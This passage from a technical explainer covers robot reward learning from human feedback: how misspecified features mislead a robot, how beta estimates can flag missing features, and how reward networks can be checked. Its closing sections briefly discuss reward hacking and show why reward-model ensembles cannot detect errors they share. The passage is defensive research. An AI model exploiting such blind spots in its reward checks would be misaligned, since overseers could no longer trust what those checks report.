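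Under their prior, motions with similar features are likely to have similar rewards. Before any feedback, the basic formula for the covariance between the rewards of two motions is exp(−θd²), where d is the distance between their feature lists and θ is a constant. With θ = 1, the rewards have a correlation of 0.99 if the features are 0.1 apart and 0.02 if they are 2 apart. From one answer, the robot therefore learns a lot about similar motions and almost nothing about very different ones. With a weighted sum, every answer affects the estimated rewards of all motions, so the robot learns faster if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features but is misled if it isn't. Bıyık and colleagues also fixed the reward of one reference motion at zero, since comparisons only give information about differences in reward.

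The robot updates this prior with a choice model like the Boltzmann one, but with normally distributed noise. The exact posterior is intractable, so the program finds the most probable rewards and fits a Gaussian around them. It then picks the question with the highest information gain, using a formula that needs only the average reward of each of the two motions and the variance of the difference between the two rewards.

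They first compared the two models in simulated driving, with four features, and in a simulated task of hitting a falling capsule into a basket, with two features. The simulated person's true reward was a weighted sum of the features in some runs and a quadratic function of them in others. Each robot asked up to 200 questions, and each experiment had five runs with different rewards. The researchers chose test motions that differed widely from one another, because random actions mostly produce dull motions, such as a car shuffling back and forth.

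When the true reward was a weighted sum, the linear model needed fewer questions to learn it, but the Gaussian process eventually matched its accuracy. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted the person's choices better. The linear model could only learn a weighted sum, however many questions the robot asked, so its accuracy varied a lot between runs depending on how closely a weighted sum approximated the quadratic. These results come from only five runs, with two to four features.

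### Ten people teaching mini-golf

Bıyık and colleagues then had ten people, aged 19 to 28, teach a real Fetch robot to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person privately gave each of eight targets a different score from 2 to 9. The robot wasn't given the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were its two features.

Speed and angle determine where the ball goes, so the features were complete. But a weighted sum of them is always highest at an extreme, such as the fastest shot at the widest angle, so it can never be highest at a target in the middle. A designer who anticipated this could have added squared features. For example, a preference for a speed of 3 can be written as −(speed − 3)². This equals −speed² + 6 × speed − 9, which is a weighted sum of speed and its square, plus a constant. Distances to each of the eight targets would also have worked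 as features, but the designer would have needed to know where the targets were.

Each person answered 50 questions in a shuffled order. Each of three methods got 15 of them, and the other five were random questions for testing predictions. The robot then took the shot that each method rated best, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9. The table gives averages.

| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the shot |
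|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, informative questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Weighted sum, informative questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |

The first method was significantly better than each of the others on both measures (p < 0.05). The linear robot occasionally got a high rating when a person's favourite target was near the edge of the range.

The second and third rows have the same accuracy but quite different ratings. A reward that is roughly right on average can predict answers to random questions, but choosing a good shot requires it to be right about which option is best. A weighted sum can get the average trend right and still always recommend a shot at the edge. The accuracy figures are also imprecise, because each person answered only five test questions. The researchers chose a task that a weighted sum over these features cannot represent,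 so the size of the gap is weak evidence about tasks in general. The study is better evidence that 15 well-chosen questions can be enough for a flexible model with two inputs. Bıyık and colleagues caution that the method becomes slow with many features and still needs someone to design them.

### Different formulas over the same features

A robot can also assume the wrong formula while still learning only a short list of unknowns. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, compared three formulas for the same features:

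- Weights only. This is the usual weighted sum, with an extra, negated copy of each feature because all weights had to be positive.
- Weights and ideal values. The robot also learns which value of each feature the person likes best, and the reward falls off exponentially on either side of it.
- Grid. The robot learns separate weights for being near the lowest, middle and highest value of each feature.

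With six features, the first two formulas have 12 unknowns and the grid has 18. In one task, a simulated teacher taught a simulated robot to arrange toppings on a pizza. The features included how much of the pizza the toppings covered and how far apart they were. Over 20 rounds, the robot chose whether to ask for a demonstration, a correction, a preference or a simple judgement of good or bad. A score near 1 means the robot's final pizza closely matched the teacher's ideal. Each figure is an average of ten sessions.

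| Formula the teacher used | Robot: weights only | Robot: weights and ideal values | Robot: grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Weights and ideal values | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Grid | 0.76 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Matching the teacher's formula usually gave the best result. The first two formulas were nearly interchangeable, but a mismatch involving the grid lowered the score much more, especially when the robot could use only preference queries. With a grid teacher, a grid robot scored 0.70, and a robot that learned weights and ideal values scored 0.09. In a second task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the choice of formula made little difference with three features. With six, it mainly affected how quickly and reliably the robot learned.

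The grid's results also show why a designer can't simply pick the formula with the most unknowns. That formula was the most detailed of the three, but it did badly with teachers who used the simpler ones.

Eleven people then taught robots that used the first two formulas, over ten rounds for each task. Both robots learned to arrange the pizza. In the spacecraft task, the robot that learned ideal values did better, and the weights-only robot got worse as teaching went on. But participants' impressions didn't match the measurements. For the pizza, 73% at least somewhat agreed that the weights-only robot had learned its goal, compared with 55% for the other robot. The measurements may also have favoured the robot that learned ideal values, because Callaghan calculated all of them using that robot's version of the features. The study doesn't clearly show which robot learns better from real people,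 whose formula nobody knows.

### When the importance of a feature depends on the situation

Someone may want the arm to keep away from a hot stove but not mind it passing over a cold one. Suppose the reward is −1 when the arm is close to a hot stove and 0 otherwise. If hot and cold stoves are equally common, and the arm is close to each half the time, the best-fitting weighted sum gives closeness a weight of −0.5 whether the stove is hot or cold. The robot would avoid cold stoves unnecessarily and penalize closeness to hot ones half as much as it should.

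*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) fixes this while keeping named features. The method gives each feature a small network that adjusts the feature's value according to the rest of the scene, so distance from the stove can count for more when the stove is hot. To train a network, the person compares two scenes and says in which one the robot better respects that feature, or that there is no difference. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted features.

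They compared this method with networks that learn a shared description of the scene from preferences on 1, 10, 25 or 50 training tasks and then learn each new reward from that description. A simulated arm carried a block, a cup or a sharp utensil, and 23 numbers described the raw state. Both approaches got the same number of preparatory queries, either 100 or 300. They then tested how well each approach learned ten new rewards.

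With 5 to 10 further preference queries, the adjusted features gave up to 15% better accuracy than the best network. They also reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many of these queries. The advantage was smaller when all three features in a task depended on the situation.

The tests favoured the structured method in some ways. The simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of situation-dependent features, and the robot started with the correct basic features. When only one feature depended on the situation, the method also knew which one, so it used all 100 preparatory queries to learn about that feature. With 50 training tasks, the competing network got two queries per task. However, the researchers let the competing networks use more complicated formulas for the final reward. The results give a good idea of how much a correct structural assumption helps, but not of how often such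 an assumption is correct for real people.

In a study with 12 people, participants taught how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the distance from the stove. Even after 25 queries, they rated the adjusted features as closer to their preferences than the original ones, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 queries. For the distance from a person, six participants described the same general preference, and the other six described five variations on it. Because people differed in how the situation mattered, a designer probably couldn't have written one formula that was correct for everyone. The study didn't include the competing networks.

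### Ten questions about the wrong things

So far, the robot has had the information it needed but has used it in the wrong formula. A missing feature causes a different problem. The earlier example had three candidates: A, who cares only about keeping the cup away from the laptop; B, who cares only about keeping it low; and C, who cares about both equally. This time, the person cares only about keeping the cup away from their body, a distance the robot doesn't measure.

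The robot asks ten questions, each comparing two motions with the same feature values as in the first question of that example. One motion has values (0.2, 0.8), far from the laptop but high, and the other has (0.8, 0.2), close to the laptop but low. The motions change from question to question, and either one may pass closer to the person. The person always picks the one that stays farther from their body. As before, the candidates start out equally likely and β is 5.

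| Times the person picked the motion that avoids the laptop | Probability of A | Probability of C | Chance of this result if body distance is unrelated to the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% | 99.96% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 21% |
| 7 | 7% | 93% | 12% |
| 8 | 61% | 39% | 4% |
| 9 | 97% | 3% | 1% |

This person cares about neither the laptop nor the height, but the robot wrongly concludes otherwise. If nine choices happen to favour the laptop, the robot is 97% sure that the person cares only about the laptop. If the choices split evenly, it is more than 99.9% sure that the person cares equally about the laptop and the height.

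C does so well because someone with C's weights would have no preference between the two motions and would choose each about half the time. A person who cared about neither feature would do the same, but none of the robot's candidates has both weights at zero. (Restricting the weights to vectors of length one, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues did, also rules out such a candidate.) After an even split in the person's choices, the robot calculates that it has at most 0.005 bits of uncertainty left to resolve, so it will soon stop asking if it uses information gain to decide when to stop.

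C's predictions are also accurate. If body distance is unrelated to the two features, then anyone who sees only those features will find the person's answers as unpredictable as coin tosses, as C implies. In a post on errors in the models that IRL relies on, Steinhardt and Evans point out that, in general, a model can predict the observed data very well and still be wrong about the hidden quantities behind it, which in reward learning are what the designer wants to learn.

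### What a wrong posterior converges to

When no hypothesis is right, more feedback usually makes the posterior concentrate on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the real answers, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

If the person sits behind the laptop, the motion that avoids the laptop might also stay farther from their body in 90% of the questions. The divergence is then 0.02 for A and 0.37 for C. Each answer multiplies the odds of A over C by about 1.4 (e^0.345) on average, so the odds reach 31 to 1 after ten typical answers and nearly 1,000 to 1 after twenty.

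In the long run, the robot settles on A if avoiding the laptop coincides with avoiding the body in more than about 79% of the questions. It settles on B if that share is below 21%, and on C if it is anywhere in between. The robot could therefore reach three different conclusions about the same person in three different kitchens, and become more certain of each one as it asked more questions.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) analyses this kind of convergence for very general models, and *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews the later results. The standard results require a single closest hypothesis and a prior that gives some probability to its neighbourhood. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the usual condition on the prior isn't enough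 by itself. Bochkina also describes simulations in which the posterior settled on a blend of hypotheses instead of the single closest one. For a short list of candidates and independent answers, as in the coffee example, the law of large numbers guarantees convergence if one candidate is closest.

The width of the posterior can be wrong too. For example, a robot might treat each piece of feedback as a noisy reading of a weight and assume the noise has a variance of 1 when it is really 4. With a flat prior and 100 readings, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1. But if the person taught the robot again from scratch, the new estimate would typically differ from the true average by about 0.2. Bochkina explains that, in misspecified models, the posterior's variance generally doesn't match the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can achieve.

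Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied what happens when two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth. They wanted to explain why Bayesian methods give suspiciously high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees. In their simplest example, a fair coin is tossed many times, and the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, there is only a 27% chance that the posterior lies between 1% and 99%, even though neither hypothesis is better and a posterior near 50% would be reasonable. Otherwise, one hypothesis gets a probability above 99%, and chance determines which one.

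Making one hypothesis slightly better fixes this only slowly. When Yang and Zhu changed one hypothesis from 40% to 42%, it was bound to win eventually, but after 1,000 tosses the worse hypothesis still had a posterior above 99% in about 15% of datasets. They conclude that the method can become overconfident before it becomes reliable.

The coffee robot would behave the same way if C were not on its list. Each answer would multiply the odds between A and B by about 20, so a six-to-four split in the answers would leave it 99.8% sure of one of them. Only an even split would leave it undecided. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar behaviour in well-known applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model received almost all the probability even though other measures of fit showed no large differences.

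A network can make these errors too. Even if its input included the positions of the cup and the person, ten answers would be far too few to distinguish the real preference from all the others that fit those answers. More varied feedback could eventually distinguish them.

### Features that are too narrow

A feature set can also be incomplete because one of its features is too narrow. A robot might measure the distance to the laptop when the person wants coffee kept away from all electronics. This feature fails when there is also a phone on the table. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) treats this as a separate type of error, alongside missing and irrelevant features, and compares several ways of correcting all three.

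Some results indicate how much each error lowers performance if nobody corrects it properly. In small simulated grids, the researchers tested Peng, Li and colleagues' method, which can add features but can't remove or broaden them. On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, it scored 0.95 when the only fault was an irrelevant feature and 0.59 when it was an overly narrow one. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that irrelevant features do less harm than missing ones. Because the grids were simple and the expert demonstrations simulated, the exact scores probably won't carry over to a real arm.

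The same work argues that users give too little feedback after deployment for a robot to learn a reward directly from raw observations. If so, the designer can't avoid the risk of an incomplete feature list just by switching to a large network. They could instead ask the user to teach the missing feature separately. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared this approach with training a deep network to learn the whole reward.

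### Adding one learned feature to a hand-written list

Katz and colleagues combined the two representations by adding a learned feature to their four hand-written driving features. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 units computed the learned feature.

Structured inference first estimated the four hand-written weights from each driver's 100 answers. The program then trained the network on the first 70 answers, starting from those weights and adjusting them every 20 rounds. It repeated the training 40 times from different starting points and used the other 30 answers to choose the best five networks.

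The learned feature improved predictions for all but one driver, even though, by the rough calculation above, 70 answers should be very few for a network with hundreds of parameters. So few answers were probably enough because the hand-written features already explained most of each driver's choices and the network had only four inputs. Adding a second learned feature brought no significant benefit.

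The fifth feature also changed how the car would drive. With the hand-written features alone, the best trajectories for 14 of the drivers were almost identical, and the other driver had often chosen to go backwards. With the learned feature, the trajectories differed more from driver to driver. All of them stayed on the road and avoided collisions except the one for the driver whose predictions had not improved. A learned feature can therefore make a reward more personal, but when training fails, as it did here despite the 30 held-out answers, it can also make a previously safe reward unsafe.

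For most drivers, the network learned a mix of speed, heading and distance from the other car, rather than a single property the designer had forgotten. All three were already on the list in some form, which suggests that the hand-written features partly described the right properties with the wrong formulas. For example, the hand-written heading feature penalised driving backwards more than driving sideways. One driver's network instead gave a high value only to headings close to straight ahead, and the value dropped quickly on either side.

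The network's original inputs also didn't show whether the gap to the other car was growing or shrinking. When Katz and colleagues added this input, the same driver's feature began to favour being in front of the other car over being behind it, though this didn't happen for every driver.

*Residual Reward Models* also uses a network to correct an initial reward. It contrasts this design with earlier work that kept the initial reward as a separate, competing objective, which required tuning the balance between the two by hand.

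Katz and colleagues did not test a reward made only of learned features, so their experiment doesn't show how much the hand-written features helped. They thought such a reward might perform well but might also need too much data to avoid overfitting. The robot had chosen its questions to learn the weights of the four hand-written features, so the answers weren't the most useful ones for training the network. Questions chosen to train the network might have improved the results.

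## Detecting that a feature is missing or poorly taught

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so a robot can assign a probability close to 1 to a hypothesis that fits badly if the others fit even worse. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* with a simulated arm that helps a person steer it towards a goal. The robot's model included two goals, and the arm followed the best path to a third. That path was improbable under both known goals but less improbable under one of them, and the robot's probability for that goal quickly rose to 1. If the robot had shared control according to this probability, it would have taken over completely and headed for the wrong goal.

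To catch the mistake, the robot has to measure how well its best hypothesis fits, which it can do with the rationality coefficient β. In the same test, the β that best fitted the arm's movement stayed low for both known goals.

### Inferring β along with the weights

Most of the methods described so far fix β in advance. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues treated it as a second unknown, so their robot keeps a joint distribution over the weights and β. Each piece of feedback updates the distribution:

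P(w, β | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | w, β) × P(w, β)

If the feature set covers what the person cares about, their behaviour looks close to optimal under some setting of the weights, and a high β fits best for that setting. If a feature is missing, their behaviour looks haphazard under every setting, and a low β always fits best. The robot therefore infers that a feature may be missing when the most probable β is below a threshold, ε, for every setting of the weights.

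Comparing β with a threshold is meaningful only if all the weight vectors have the same length. Otherwise, the robot could lower β and lengthen the weights without changing its predictions.

Inferring β also makes the robot less overconfident about the weights. In the ten-question example from the previous section, the person cared only about keeping the cup away from their body, and the robot had three wrong hypotheses: A (laptop only), B (height only) and C (both). With β fixed at 5, an even split in the answers left the robot 99.96% sure of C. If it had instead started with β equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, the same answers would have given C a probability of 48%, and A and B 26% each. At β = 0, both answers to each question are equally likely under every hypothesis, so A and B can also explain the even split.

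### Twelve demonstrations in each of four situations

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were effort, height and closeness to the laptop. The robot considered 19 settings of the feature weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. The researchers approximated the sum over every motion with 1,500 motions, each optimised for randomly chosen weights. They analysed the demonstrations individually and then all 12 together.

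| What people were teaching | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop (feature present) | Ten of the 12 gave the right weights and a high β | Right weights, β around 1 |
| Keep the cup away from the body (feature missing) | No clear weights, low β | No clear weights, even lower β |
| The same, from another starting position | Some gave a laptop weight and a high β, others no clear weights and a low β | Low β, slightly favouring the laptop |
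| Keep the cup near the table (feature present) | Several settings of the weights plausible | Right weights, fairly high β |

The first two rows show the test working as intended. In the first row, two demonstrations came too close to the laptop. The best single demonstration gave a β of 100, but these two lowered the combined value to about 1. A threshold therefore has to allow for ordinary sloppiness in the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set it.

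In the last row, the problem was the feature's formula. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole motion, so the best possible demonstration lowered the cup immediately and then kept it close to the table. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them but which the robot treated as an error. A lower-than-expected β can therefore also mean that the designer included the right feature but chose the wrong formula for it.

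The researchers judged the results by the shape of each posterior and did not set a threshold, so the study doesn't show how often the method would raise false alarms or miss a problem. Combining the demonstrations also treats 12 people as one teacher. A single user would have to demonstrate the task many times with the same view of it, perhaps making the same mistake each time.

### Estimating β from a push

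The joint update is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β directly from the push:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

- u is the push, measured as the turning force at each joint, and |u|² is its squared size, which stands for the person's effort.
- u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's listed features by the same amount.
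- λ is how much the model assumes people dislike effort.
- k is the number of components in the push, one for each joint.

The formula assumes that the person first decides what feature values they want and then chooses a push that produces them. All pushes that produce those values lead to motions with the same reward, so the Boltzmann model compares them only by effort. Bobu and colleagues approximate the sum over these pushes with a bell curve centred on u*. The log-likelihood of the actual push is then, up to a constant, (k/2) log β − βλ(|u|² − |u*|²), which is highest at the value of β above.

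In a simplified example, a push has three components, λ is 1, and height is the robot's only feature. A person who wants the cup lower pushes with a force of 4.8 downwards and 1.4 sideways, a total force of 5. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 4.8 straight down. The wasted effort is 25 − 23.04 = 1.96, so β is 3/(2 × 1.96), or about 0.77. Another person wants the cup farther from their body and pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways. The total force is again 5, but a downward push of 3 would have changed the height just as much. The wasted effort is therefore 25 − 9 = 16, and β is only 0.09. The second push looks inefficient because the robot has no feature for the cup's distance from the person's body.

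Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues gave an earlier form of this estimate, without λ, in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). They also ran the two studies of corrections that the 2020 paper reports. In the first, 12 people each corrected a robot arm carrying a cup by adjusting its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn during the study, and the researchers later calculated what β would have been if the robot had known about some of these features but not others.

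β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). When the feature was missing, β was close to zero. When it was present, β was higher on average but varied widely, because some people corrected the arm more skilfully than others. A low β from one push is therefore only weak evidence of a missing feature. Even when people were correcting a feature the robot lacked, their pushes noticeably changed the features it had, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned preferences that nobody meant to teach.

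In the second study, another 12 people corrected the robot while it learned. The robot used the β values from the first study to estimate the probability that each push concerned a listed feature, and it changed its weights less when that probability was low. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant also taught a version of the robot that kept β fixed.

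The researchers measured regret as the difference between the feature values of the robot's motion and those of the ideal motion. Estimating β significantly reduced regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, regret did not detectably differ (p = 0.9991), although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small increase. Participants noticed less unintended learning when β was estimated (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the two versions differently on whether the robot had understood the task or done it as they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot that disregards a push does not learn what the person meant by it.

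The conditions were favourable for the method. Participants saw the motion they were supposed to teach, and the researchers had calibrated β on labelled pushes with the same arm and similar corrections. Bobu and colleagues say they can't yet automate this calibration, so in a new home with new features, somebody would have to collect new labelled pushes.

### A correlated feature can hide the problem

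The ten-question example also shows when the test fails. Each question compared a motion that kept the cup away from the laptop with one that kept it low. Under hypothesis A, the two motions differ in reward by 0.6, so the probability of picking the first is 1/(1 + e^(−0.6β)). The best-fitting β for A makes this probability equal to the share of answers that picked the first motion.

| Times the person picked the motion that avoids the laptop | Best β for hypothesis A |
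|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 3.7 |

B's best β is 0 in every row. C gives both motions the same reward, so it predicts a 50% chance of each answer whatever β is, and the answers provide no evidence about its β. A robot that waits for evidence of a low β under every hypothesis would never raise an alarm from these questions alone. It would also have to ask the person to compare two motions to which C gives different rewards, such as (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8).

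Leaving C aside, suppose the robot raises an alarm when the best β is below 1 for both A and B. If the person's distance from the cup is unrelated to the two features, the probability of an alarm is 66% after ten answers and above 99% after 100.

But more answers don't help if the missing feature is correlated with a listed one. If avoiding the laptop also keeps the cup away from the person in 90% of the questions, A's best β settles near 3.7 however many questions the robot asks, because the person's answers look like those of someone who cares about the laptop and occasionally makes mistakes. The same thing happened with real people in the third row of the demonstration results, where some motions that avoided the body also avoided the laptop.

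Changing the scene would expose the problem. Suppose the person moves to the other side of the table, where avoiding the laptop keeps the cup away from them in only 10% of the questions. With equal numbers of answers from the two seats, A's best β would return to 0. Bobu and colleagues likewise argue that the robot needs varied feedback, because a wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain all of it.

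### Unreliable teachers and long feature lists

A low β can also result from how the person chooses. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a faulty feature set from a faulty model of how people choose. For example, someone who has A's weights but chooses carelessly, with a β of 0.5, would pick the motion that avoids the laptop only 57% of the time. The robot would treat the low β as a sign of a missing feature even though its list was complete.

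A designer could reduce this confusion by first measuring the person's β on a task with a known reward. If β is high there but drops whenever the arm passes close to the person, a missing feature is a better explanation than carelessness. But this check won't catch a consistent bias. If someone always misjudges the distance between the cup and the laptop because of where they sit, their behaviour may fit the wrong weights very well, and β will stay high.

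Detection also gets harder as the feature list gets longer. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) calls this the method's greatest drawback. A more expressive set of hypotheses is more likely to contain one that explains the feedback by coincidence. Under the alarm rule, one hypothesis with a high β is enough to prevent an alarm.

Suppose a person answers ten varied questions, and their answers are unrelated to every feature on the robot's list. Some setting of the weights may still agree with all ten answers by chance, with a probability given by Cover's function-counting theorem. If so, the fit keeps improving as β increases, so the robot sees no sign of a fault.

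| Number of features | Chance that some setting of the weights fits all ten answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 98% |

With eight features, the chance falls to 50% after 16 answers and 0.4% after 30. Including extra features, as advised earlier, therefore makes it less likely that the list omits something important, but the robot needs more feedback to detect an omission if there is one.

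### Features that are present but poorly taught

The test for missing features can't detect an underspecified one. If someone concentrates on keeping the cup upright and low and neglects its distance from the laptop, a laptop weight of zero fits their demonstrations well, so β is high even if the person cares about the laptop.

*Robots That Know What to Ask*, the May 2026 paper by Merker and colleagues, looks for this problem in the variation itself. When people attend to a feature, its value tends to be similar across their demonstrations, and when they neglect it, its value tends to vary more. The method has four steps:

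1. For each feature, calculate the variance of its total value across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this variance with two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attend to the feature and one for those who ignore it. These come from simulated demonstrators, because what counts as a large variance depends on the feature's units and on the scene.
3. Calculate the probability of every possible set of neglected features, and pick the most probable set.
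4. Tell the person which features the robot is uncertain about, and ask for more demonstrations that focus on them.

Suppose the variance in laptop distance is three times as likely if the person neglected the laptop, and the variance in height is five times as likely if they attended to height. If neglect and attention were equally probable beforehand, the probability of neglect is now 75% for the laptop and 17% for height. The most probable explanation is that the person neglected only the laptop, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.83, or about 62%.

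The last step is necessary because people's demonstrations also vary when they don't care about a feature. As in the October method, a language model picks out the irrelevant features, so the robot doesn't ask about the apple. Excluding them also keeps the third step manageable, since eight features have 256 subsets and four have 16.

The robot then learns from both sets of demonstrations. For the original set, it assumes a low rationality coefficient on the neglected features and a high one on the rest, and for the new set it assumes the reverse. The low coefficients keep it from mistaking the original variation in the neglected features for indifference, or the person's carelessness about the other features in the new set for a change in preferences.

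In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five targeted ones. With one of four features neglected, the method learned a better reward than one that asked about randomly chosen features. With two neglected, it still did better, but how much better depended on which two. Adding four irrelevant objects did not remove the advantage. Neglect didn't always do harm. When demonstrators ignored the cup's height, the learned reward was already good, because motions that suited the other three features tended to suit height as well.

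Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to give corrective demonstrations on a real arm. The robot either requested them without guidance, first performed the motion it had learned, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each participant gave three demonstrations per request for each of two neglected features, the distance from a person and the distance from the laptop. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of flawed demonstrations and measured the change in reward as a share of the available range.

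| How the robot asked | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Performing its learned motion | −0.016 |
| Naming the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the improvement was only about 2% of the range, and most of it depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. Without the different rationality coefficients, the reward after naming the feature changed by −0.017, no better than with the other requests. When the researchers used those coefficients for all three kinds of request, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature probably helped mainly because the robot could then interpret the demonstrations in light of what the person was trying to show.

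When a request named a feature, most participants said they had emphasised it, whereas those who watched the robot's motion often picked out the wrong problem. But some took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. The spread of participants' average laptop distances more than doubled, from 0.062 with unguided requests to 0.137. A clearer question could probably have avoided this. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload. Five participants preferred it, five preferred watching the robot's motion, and two preferred no guidance.

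The study also did not test the diagnosis on people, because the robot always named the right feature. Variance has several weaknesses as a sign of neglect. If someone passes too close to the laptop in every demonstration, the distance varies little, so the method would count the laptop as well taught. If every possible route passes the laptop at about the same distance, the variance is low whether or not the person pays attention to it. The method also assumes that the features vary independently. If the laptop is next to the person, neglecting one will usually make both distances vary, which the method could count as two separate pieces of evidence.

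Giving further demonstrations also takes physical effort. In their October paper, which uses the same diagnosis to build an informed prior, Merker and colleagues compared people who gave further demonstrations with people who answered preference queries with explanations. On a 100-point scale, the demonstration group rated physical demand at 31.7 on average, and the query group rated it at 3.8. The difference in overall workload was not significant.

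### Checks on a neural network

A reward network has no separate β to inspect, and a big enough network can fit ten random answers with apparent certainty. The designer can instead set aside some of the person's answers and check how well the network predicts them. If the answers depend on something missing from its input, the network will usually predict them poorly. A small set of answers gives only a rough estimate of accuracy, though. If the true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy measured on 30 answers will typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

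Testing on held-out answers misses the same problem that β misses. A coincidence in the training scenes that misleads the network also helps it pass a test drawn from those scenes, as happened with the networks Tien and colleagues studied.

The behaviour in the test set matters as much as its size. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three general-purpose robot reward models on real robot attempts that people had scored. The models were ReWiND, GPT-5 used without further training, and a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict rewards. They ranked 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as people did when the task was picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% when it required a tool. Guessing would give 50%.

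Checking only that a model's scores rise during successful videos can miss such failures. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising because the task still seemed to be progressing. Tian and colleagues argue that developers should collect more videos of bad robot behaviour. Showing the GPT-5 method some real failures as examples brought its rankings closer to people's. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better without such examples, but a designer still needs failures in the test set to check this.

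A designer can also train several networks on the same feedback from different starting weights and compare their scores for a new motion. If the scores differ, the feedback was not enough to determine how good that motion is. In the earlier feeding example, if one network learned the correct reward and another the wrong one, their scores would differ by 40 for a spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth, which would alert the designer before the robot tried that motion.

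Studies of other learned rewards support the idea. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that 25 reward models for language models performed similarly on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that single networks in a small simulated environment gave some unfamiliar states spuriously high rewards. Averaging five networks lowered these rewards, so a new policy was less likely to pursue them.

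However, networks can agree because they share a mistake. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models that started from the same pretrained network agreed with one another more than models that started from different ones, and they tended to overrate the same outputs. Robot reward models built from the same vision-language model could have the same problem.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal a shared error. They studied language-model judges and reward models, but the algebra applies to any group of scores. Suppose each of J networks gives a motion its true reward plus an error c that they all share and an independent error u of its own. Then

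variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The second formula does not include the shared error. With five networks, Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 0.5, the disagreement is 0.4 but the error variance is 4.1. If instead there is no shared error and Var(u) = 5, the disagreement is ten times as large, yet the error variance is 1. Afrin and Shihab also cite Gleave and Irving, who found in 2022 that the uncertainty estimated by an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to the models' actual error.

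If the coffee robot's five networks never receive the person's position as an input, none of them can account for it, even if they are initialized differently. Samples from a posterior over the wrong features can agree for the same reason. Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone can't separate a shared error from the true reward without further assumptions, so the designer needs outside evidence. One practical way to get it is to ask the person to judge the motions that the learned reward ranks highest, especially in scenes that differ from those used for teaching.

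## Adding and correcting features with the person's help

When a low β suggests that a feature is missing, the robot can ignore the feedback it can't explain, but then it will never learn what the person meant. It could instead train a network on raw measurements, but that usually takes more feedback than one user will give. A third option is to fix the feature set and keep the rest of the reward, but then the person needs some way to teach the robot the missing feature.

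### Teaching a feature by guiding the arm

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues developed Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), in which the person teaches one feature at a time with feature traces. In a feature trace, the person guides the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the coffee robot about their lap, the person would hold the cup directly over it, move the cup away until the distance felt comfortable, and repeat this from other heights and in other directions.

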